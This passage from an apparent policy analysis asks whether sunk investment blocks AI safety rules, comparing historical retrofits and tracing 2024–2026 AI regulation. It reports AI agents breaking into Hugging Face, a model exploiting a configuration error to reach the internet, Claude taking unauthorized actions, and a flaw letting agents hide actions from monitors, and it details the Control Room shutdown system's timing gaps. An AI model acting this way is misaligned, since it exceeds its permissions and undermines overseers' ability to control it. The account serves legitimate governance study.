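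By June 2008, the notional value of privately arranged derivatives had reached $684 trillion worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. The insurer AIG had promised to pay investors if certain mortgage securities failed, but it had not deposited money at the outset because its credit rating was high. When AIG could not meet its obligations, the US government committed more than $180 billion to save it. The government eventually recovered the money with a profit, according to *Keynote Address Timothy G. Massad before the District of Columbia Bar* (Massad, 2015).

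The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 law "a key turning point" on the way to the crisis. In *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey, 2011), three of its members rejected explanations that relied on any single cause, including unregulated derivatives. Nobody knows whether Born's inquiry would have led to rules that prevented AIG's collapse, because the swaps that ruined the company barely existed in 1998.

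In 2010 Congress required many new swaps to go through a clearing house, a company that stands between the two sides and collects deposits so that one trader's failure does not ruin the other. It exempted existing swaps as long as someone reported them to regulators, so regulators learned what swaps were outstanding without anyone having to rewrite contracts. The exemption mattered less every year because old swaps expired. About 75% of outstanding swaps went through clearing houses by July 2015, up from 16% in December 2007, according to Massad. Banks and other financial companies bore most of the cost, since Congress let businesses such as airlines avoid clearing when they used swaps to reduce their own risks.

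### How the cases compare

The periods in the table run from an early, specific warning to the time when most of the industry complied. The dates are partly a matter of judgement, especially for reactors, where the NRC issued many separate requirements.

| Case | Installed base | Disaster before the rule? | Substitute available? | Speed of replacement | Who paid | Years from warning to compliance |
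|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors after Three Mile Island | About 70 reactors | Yes | Retrofits, but no quick replacement for the plants | Decades | Mostly electricity customers | About 12 (1977–1989), with some work unfinished |
| Medicines | Over 3,400 products | Yes, mainly abroad | Usually | Months to a few years | Manufacturers and taxpayers | About 24 (1960–1984) |
| Train control | About 57,500 miles of route | Yes | Equipment partly undeveloped in 2008 | Slow, since railways had to fit tracks and trains | Railways, passengers and taxpayers | About 51 (1969–2020) |
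| Leaded petrol | Over 100 million vehicles | No single disaster in the 1970s | Yes | 10 to 20 years for most cars | Refineries and drivers | About 71 (1925–1996) |
| Derivatives | Hundreds of trillions of dollars in notional value | Yes | Yes, clearing houses | Months to years for most contracts | Mostly financial companies | About 15 (1998–2013) |

In four of the five cases, the government acted after a highly visible disaster. The exception was leaded petrol, where carmakers needed unleaded fuel for their own reasons. A disaster was not always enough. Congress deregulated swaps after Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed, and the NRC did not require filters after Fukushima.

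Rules did not consistently take longer to apply where the installed base was larger. Derivatives were the largest market by far, but clearing began in 2013, less than three years after Congress required it, because traders could apply the rule to new contracts and let the old ones expire. Medicines were also easy to replace, yet the FDA's review of them took more than 20 years after the law passed, and much of that delay came from a lack of staff.

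For trains, petrol and derivatives, most of the wait came before the government adopted a rule. Congress took 39 years to act, and railways then needed 12 years to comply. Sunk investment probably contributed to the earlier delay, but so did doubts about the benefits. With petrol, the government missed its best opportunity to act, which came before the installed base existed.

These cases support a weaker version of the hypothesis. A government can impose safety rules on an established industry, even expensive ones, but it usually waits for visible harm and then needs years to enforce them. AI chips and models are replaced quickly, as swaps are, so companies might comply quickly once a rule existed. Fast compliance would not help much if the first visible harm were a catastrophe.

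The five cases are well-known examples and not a random sample, so they cannot show how often late rules succeed. All five industries eventually faced stricter rules, which leaves out industries where opponents blocked them permanently. The delays may also look longer than they should, because people remember Henderson's warning about lead and forget warnings that proved wrong.

Successful early rules are even harder to count, because the harm they prevent never happens. Kelsey could block thalidomide only because a 1938 law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe. Her success is famous because other countries approved the drug and it caused birth defects there. Congress had passed the 1938 law after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans.

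## Which parts of an AI system can still be changed after release?

An AI company can change some parts of its product in an afternoon, but it cannot change a model file that someone has already downloaded. By comparison, US railways took twelve years to install automatic brakes because they had to fit equipment to trains and along thousands of miles of track. The table lists the parts of an AI system from easiest to hardest to change. The times are rough and assume that the company cooperates.

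| Part | What a rule could require | Who would do the work | Time needed | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Filters, monitoring, limits on use, withdrawal | The company running it | Minutes to weeks | Harm that users have already suffered |
| Trained model | Retraining and new tests | The developer | Weeks to months | Copies that customers have already adapted |
| Data centre | Better network and physical security | The operator | Weeks for software, possibly years for construction | Thefts that have already happened |
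| Chips already sold | Location checks | The chip maker and the owner | Months, if the chip has the right circuits | The lack of those circuits |
| Open weights | An end to official downloads | The developer and websites | Hours | Copies that people already have |

### Hosted services

Most people use AI through a hosted service, where the model runs in a data centre and users send it requests over the internet. The company can add a filter, rewrite the model's standing instructions or replace the model, and every user gets the change.

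In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's tests before release had not caught the problem.

OpenAI found another gap in its tests in 2026 while using an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff noticed unwanted behaviour, paused access and wrote new tests. OpenAI says it caught the problem early because the model's use was limited and monitored.

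A quick software change does not always solve the problem, as Tesla's recall of December 2023 illustrates. The recall covered about two million cars, nearly all those Tesla had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars new software with more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver, so they did not have to go to a garage. The update began reaching cars within days, but the US road safety regulator had been investigating for more than two years, since August 2021.

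In April 2024 the regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes before the recall in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. It also opened a new investigation into whether the update worked. Cars with the new software had crashed too, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The regulator soon listed 20 crashes involving updated cars. Two million cars will have some crashes under any software, so that number alone does not show that the update failed. A fair test would compare crashes per mile before and after the update.

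An AI company could comply with a safety rule half-heartedly, for example by adding a protection that users can switch off. A regulator would need not only proof that the company had made the change, but also data on what happened afterward.

### Stopping a model altogether

OpenAI halted work on its most capable models several times in 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. In response, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

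OpenAI's next pause was broader, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed without internet access. OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but its safety "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

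In November OpenAI described a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI's *Control Room*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
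3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the computer that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay is at most 35 seconds. It occurs because the computers store permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it recovers.

People may take much longer to decide than the system takes to act. Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, the monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the job, according to Fortune (2026). That hour is about a hundred times as long as the 35 seconds. The system also cannot stop activity that nobody notices. Safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents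 could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while reportedly preparing stock market listings at valuations of a trillion dollars (Fortune). The pauses are evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis, that a company with so much money at stake could never stop. But each company chose what to stop and when to start again. Anthropic soon resumed most of the paused work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A government that ordered a halt would need its own way to check that the company had obeyed.

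The pauses also left ChatGPT running, so they provide little evidence of what it would cost to halt a service that businesses use. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system, which already has ways to withdraw a model.

OpenAI has not published the cost of the September pause. In August it mentioned "great cost and delays" to its research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). At the rental prices given earlier, $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack of 72 AI chips, leaving 1,000 racks idle for 11 days would waste roughly $200 million to $300 million of computing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many racks the pause affected, and the company could have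 used them for security tests or for serving customers. Falling behind a competitor might have cost it more than the idle chips.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. If the indebted $10 billion data centre described earlier had to do this much monitoring on its existing chips, every 100 units of paid work would need 20 units of monitoring, so it would lose a sixth of its capacity. At unchanged prices, its revenue would fall by about 17% and its debt cover would drop from 1.37 to about 1.04, narrowly avoiding default. In practice, the price of computing would probably rise if every operator had to do this. OpenAI's figure also comes from research jobs, which may need closer monitoring than ordinary customers do.

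### Trained models

A filter does not change the model behind it, so if the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, a user who gets past the filter can still get the instructions. A stricter rule could require the developer to change the model itself.

Developers usually change a finished model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning needs far less computing than the original training, but the model may behave well only in situations that resemble the examples. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

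Kutasov and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models on cases similar to those in a safety test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training looked quite different from the test.

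A retrofit to a model is harder to inspect than a retrofit to a train. An inspector can run a train past a stop signal and see whether the brakes come on. A model that passes a safety test may have become safer, or it may have learned only to handle that kind of test. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some of its tests secret from the developer.

Removing dangerous knowledge is harder than discouraging its use. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that keeps knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses in separate modules within a model. The developer can switch a module off for most customers and on for others, such as a vaccine laboratory. But the modules have to be built in during the original training, so the method does not help with models that already exist. For those, the surest remedy would be to train a new model without the dangerous material,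 which takes months and costs as much as any other new model.

Developers replace their models often, so a rule could let them choose between fixing an old model and retiring it by a certain date. Users might object, as they did over GPT-4o, but the developer would lose little of its investment if a successor was nearly ready.

Even a good repair may not reach every product built on a model. Other companies adapt the developer's model, and Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that a small defect in the original can spread to every adapted version. A hospital that runs an adapted copy on its own closed network will not receive the developer's update automatically. It has to install the new version, adapt it again and repeat its own tests.

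### Data centres

A safety rule for data centres would mostly concern theft and escape. It could require the operator to stop outsiders from copying a model's weights and stop the model from reaching computers it is not supposed to use.

Much of this is software work. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put stronger barriers around jobs that run model-written code, and isolated risky jobs from the internet so that a single breach would not be enough to reach it. This work had started by mid-August, but many jobs involving OpenAI's new Astra models had not yet moved to the more secure environments.

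Protecting a model against foreign intelligence services is more demanding. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing employees to planting compromised hardware. It defines five levels of security and concludes that AI companies could not reach the highest level without help from national security agencies. An operator might have to rebuild entrances, replace network equipment and vet its suppliers again, which is easier before the building is full of working chips.

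The cost depends largely on how long the chips have to be switched off. The $10 billion data centre earns $2 billion a year above its running costs, so shutting it down completely for a month would cost the owner about $167 million, plus the price of the work. Refitting a tenth of the building each month would lose the same amount, but would spread the loss over ten months and let most customers stay. If the owner was about to replace the chips anyway, it could do the security work at the same time and lose much less.

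### Chips already sold

Governments want AI chips to report their location, mainly to stop smugglers from moving them to countries under export controls. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because that is how far light travels in half that time. The chip's owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

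Software can add a location check to some existing chips. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built an optional location feature for customers to install. It planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have better security circuits than earlier generations, and was considering options for the older ones. If a chip lacks a well-protected key, an update cannot add one that is as hard to steal. An update also does nothing if the owner refuses to install it, as a smuggler would.

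Proposals in the United States have focused on chips that companies have not yet exported. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would not cover chips that stay with their foreign owners. House members introduced a similar bill that month, and in July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks, including those that existing chips could already perform.

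Enforcing a limit on large training runs would require either inspections or chips that can restrict their own use, because a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Nvidia tried a restriction in February 2021, when gamers were complaining that cryptocurrency miners bought all its graphics cards. It designed a new card, the RTX 3060, to mine the currency ether at about half speed, and said it would not slow down cards it had already sold. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its software that removed the limit. A government that restricted AI training this way would face opponents with more money than the miners had.

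### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over that version. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but it could not delete the copies on people's own computers.

Users can also remove a model's safety training. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's general abilities. A developer can publish a safer version later, but users can keep using the old one.

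Kolt and colleagues compare late intervention in AI to closing borders after a disease has spread, which works far less well than closing them earlier. The comparison fits open weights well because each copy can be copied again, but it fits hosted services badly because the company can still change them all at once.

A government keeps some influence over large open models because running them takes expensive computers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Most users would therefore rent computing from a cloud company, and a rule could forbid cloud companies from running versions without safeguards. But a single server often holds eight such chips, so a criminal group with enough money could buy one.

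The remaining option is to make the model safer before publishing its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons from models' training data. The models still lacked the knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than other safeguards had withstood. However, they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question. Publishing weights is the clearest case in AI for setting rules before release, because even a government that faced no opposition could not recall them afterward.

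### How quickly new chips outnumber exempt ones

If legislators exempted existing chips from a rule, the exemption would lose importance as companies installed new ones. Suppose total computing capacity grows by a factor g each year and nobody retires any chips. After t years, the exempt chips' share of the total is:

share = 1 / gᵗ

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, which makes g about 3.3. The table compares this rate with slower growth and with a stock growing only 3% a year, as a mature industry's might.

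| Yearly growth factor | Exempt share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1.9 years |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.5 years |
| 1.03 | 97% | 94% | 92% | 78 years |

Coal plants were close to the bottom row, and they lasted longer than Congress had expected. For AI chips, an exemption for existing hardware would matter much less, as long as the industry kept growing. The formula overstates the exempt share, since some old chips will break or become too expensive to run. But if investment collapsed, g would fall towards 1 and the exempt chips would remain a large part of the total.

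If computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, a legislature that waited two years would exempt about eleven times as much of it as one that acted today. The exempt share of total capacity would shrink just as fast in either case.

Even a small share of exempt chips can pose a serious risk. If better methods halved the computing needed to train a particular dangerous model every year, the exempt chips could train eight times as many such models after three years as at the start. Exempting 3% of capacity would hardly matter for a rule about total electricity use, but it could defeat a rule meant to stop anyone from training that model.

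The exempt chips' share of computing shrinks faster than their owners' debts. After three years at the current growth rate, those chips would provide only 3% of all computing, but a 15-year loan on the building that houses them would have twelve years left, so the owner would still have a reason to fight a rule on newer chips.

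## Has the barrier already shown up in AI law?

The European Union (EU) had to decide how to treat existing systems when it adopted the AI Act in 2024. It exempted some of them and set later deadlines for others. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old wording next to the new. These are the rules now in force:

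| What is already on sale or in use | Cut-off date | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, sound or video | 2 August 2026 | Marks that identify the output as AI-made, by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly |
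| High-risk systems inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |

The exemption for high-risk systems applies to a whole design, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment program on 1 December 2027 can go on selling identical copies without certifying them. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which gives the company a reason to put off improvements or describe them as minor, as Duke Energy did with changes to its boilers. But few AI companies leave a product unchanged for long, so many exemptions may lapse within a year or two.

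The Omnibus also widened the exemption. The 2024 text exempted only high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. For recruitment software and similar systems, the cut-off is now 16 months later. If the number of such systems doubled every year, the later date would exempt about two and a half times as many.

Developers of general-purpose models have far more money at stake than sellers of recruitment software, yet the EU gave them extra time to comply and no exemption. The lack of an exemption may make little difference to them, because few models released before August 2025 will still be on sale in August 2027.

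When a harm is obvious, the EU has been willing to apply new rules to existing systems quickly. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems, including those already on the market, that are intended for making child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people who have not consented. Other systems need reasonable safeguards against producing such images.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

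Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its two main stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that the national authorities that would supervise companies were late too. For instance, a company cannot easily prove that its system is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy.

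In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, also called in an open letter for a two-year pause. Many of the signatories mainly used AI in some other business, so they had reason to dislike compliance costs even if they had no money in data centres. Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, also wanted to pause the high-risk rules. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus that November as part of a wider package on digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

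Sunk investment is a poor explanation for this delay, because the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, who are the biggest investors. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. The Omnibus also strengthened the EU's AI Office, which can now inspect companies' premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

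Most of the biggest investors are American, however, so European legislators put less of their own voters' savings at risk when they regulate AI. The hypothesis that sunk capital impedes later safety rules needs to be tested in the United States, whose voters have more savings at stake.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and, starting in 2026, hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

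Companies' views of the bill did not correspond to their investments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that mostly holds shares in start-ups. Elon Musk supported it while his company xAI was equipping a huge data centre in Memphis. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI warned about losing people rather than fixed investments, saying that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

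A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026, it has required companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that develop the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

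New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

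Both states gave up their strictest controls on future models. If sunk investment were the main obstacle, they should have dropped the duties on existing models first. SB 53 requires a detailed report only for new or substantially modified models, but its incident reporting covers models that were already in use. This pattern suggests that the main obstacle was a general dislike of regulation, or a fear of losing companies to other states. The evidence is weak, though, because reporting an incident costs so little that companies had hardly any reason to seek an exemption for old models.

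### The attempts at pre-emption

Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from making such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead used federal broadband money to put pressure on states. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The opposition was smaller than the vote suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters of pre-emption voted for removal after a compromise collapsed.

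President Trump took up the cause that November, writing on social media that AI investment was driving the economy and that overregulation by the states threatened it. In the same post, he warned that China would catch up. His executive order of December 2025 likewise credited his policies with trillions of dollars of investment, then described a race with adversaries. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

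That month Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 attempt, published a draft bill that combined pre-emption with a duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that by mid-September Congress was still divided on AI regulation and no vote was in sight.

The timing suggests that sunk investment did not cause the administration's hands-off AI policy. Trump told officials to undo his predecessor's AI rules in January 2025, before companies did most of their borrowing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the White House then saw AI as a race, mainly with China, and believed that a hands-off approach would win it. As companies borrowed more, the administration became somewhat more cautious. In June 2026 Trump signed an order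 that gave the government early access to powerful new models. Companies' investments may still have made the policy harder to reverse.

Industry pressure did weaken that order. A draft from May would have allowed 90 days for the review. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from his former adviser David Sacks, and the final order allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Even a company with no debt has reason to object to a long review, because the wait shortens its lead over competitors. If a new model stays ahead for six months, a 90-day wait before release uses up half of that lead, and a 30-day wait a sixth.

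### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the AI industry to slow down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

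He did not propose a halt to training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and wanted governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify compliance.

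Amodei expected companies to need the government's help with the second step. An agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, which prohibits collusion.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and Musk replied "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

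The government responded within two days, and *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) collects the replies. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and that negative forces were warning of things that would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China, and said companies were responsible for making their products safe. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the administration was studying a "kill switch" but preferred the private sector to manage any slowdown. On Monday Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

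Competition with China, doubt about the risks and a belief in light regulation appear in these replies, but investment does not. Sacks had, however, said in May that stopping AI progress would be like halting the economy. Politicians may avoid mentioning a motive that sounds bad, but they had boasted about AI investment before.

Congress might not have acted whatever the president thought. ABC News notes that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety had repeatedly stalled, and quotes Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, asking what else Congress had managed to do. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Not all Republicans shared the president's view. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, wanted a much bigger federal role.

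### The vote on electricity costs

Four days after Amodei's essay, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). The bill deals with the cost of the grid equipment that a utility has to build for a large new customer. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on a substation and power lines for a data centre, and the developer pays $100 million and then cancels. If the utility divides the remaining $200 million among 500,000 households, each pays $400 for equipment that nobody needs.

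The bill's standard would make the developer pay the whole cost, including any stranded part, and provide financial guarantees before construction. The standard would apply to new electricity agreements for sites that use at least 100 megawatts. But Saunders points out that state regulators would only have to consider it. They would have a year to begin and two years to decide, and could reject the standard if they explained why. States that had already held such a proceeding would not need another.

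Legislators took little political risk in voting for the ratepayer protection bill. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that both lead sponsors were in competitive election races. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, cites analysts who thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the elections.

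The vote still fits badly with a simple version of the hypothesis, in which more investment means more political protection. Data centres had become unpopular partly because there were so many of them. Households could see the cost on their electricity bills, while the profits went to companies elsewhere. The bill's limited scope fits the hypothesis better, since it would not change existing electricity agreements.

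### A voluntary accord

On 29 September the White House and the industry agreed on a substitute for legislation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking others.

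The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it but called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

The day's financial news was about money that AI companies had not yet raised. In leaked listing documents, Anthropic described a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors, though Altman said it would not list its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". Companies that need new money have a reason to avoid strict rules even if they have sunk nothing so far. They also have a reason to reassure investors, and a voluntary accord is an easy way to do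 that.

### Heavily invested companies that ask for rules

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has large sums at stake, having promised a year earlier to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft alone. Its support for binding rules suggests that sunk investment does not always lead companies to resist them.

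Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a less flattering explanation. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. A company in the lead can gain from a rule that slows everyone. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf's explanation fits Altman and Musk less well, because their companies were behind. They may have expected a slowdown to help them catch up, or may have agreed with Amodei.

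The proposals also spare most of what companies have already built. If development slowed, data centres could keep serving customers, and existing models and chips would take longer to become obsolete. Gil Luria made a similar argument about the hyperscalers after the market moves of 14 September. A company can therefore ask for this kind of rule while defending its sunk capital. Support for a rule that closed working data centres would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

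In January, Amodei himself had described money as an obstacle to regulation. Quartz reports that he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) was writing about the money companies could earn from AI each year. The prospect of those earnings would make companies resist rules even if they rented all their computers and had no debt.

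### Campaign money and the November elections

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light national regulation. It raised about $125 million that year. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Meta set up its own campaign groups. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

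Donors did not divide according to how much capital they had sunk. Meta and Anthropic both have enormous computing commitments, but they funded opposite sides. Andreessen Horowitz, another donor, mostly owns shares in young companies, many of which rent their computing. OpenAI's leaders also appeared divided, since Brockman was funding opponents of strict rules in the same year that Altman backed a slowdown.

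Leading the Future's first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Complying with that law would cost a large AI company very little, so the donors were probably more worried about laws that might follow it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump could still veto it.

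The industry's poor results are only modest evidence against the claim that organised opposition leads to weaker rules. Transformer doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Also, when a party wins by a wide margin, many of its candidates win regardless of who pays for their advertisements. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so nobody yet knows how its members will vote on a safety rule.

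Public opinion had already moved against the industry. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good. These figures do not show that people would accept losing an AI service they use. GPT-4o's retirement showed that people tend to protest about a particular product, and a poll about "AI development" is not about one.

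### Local limits on data centres

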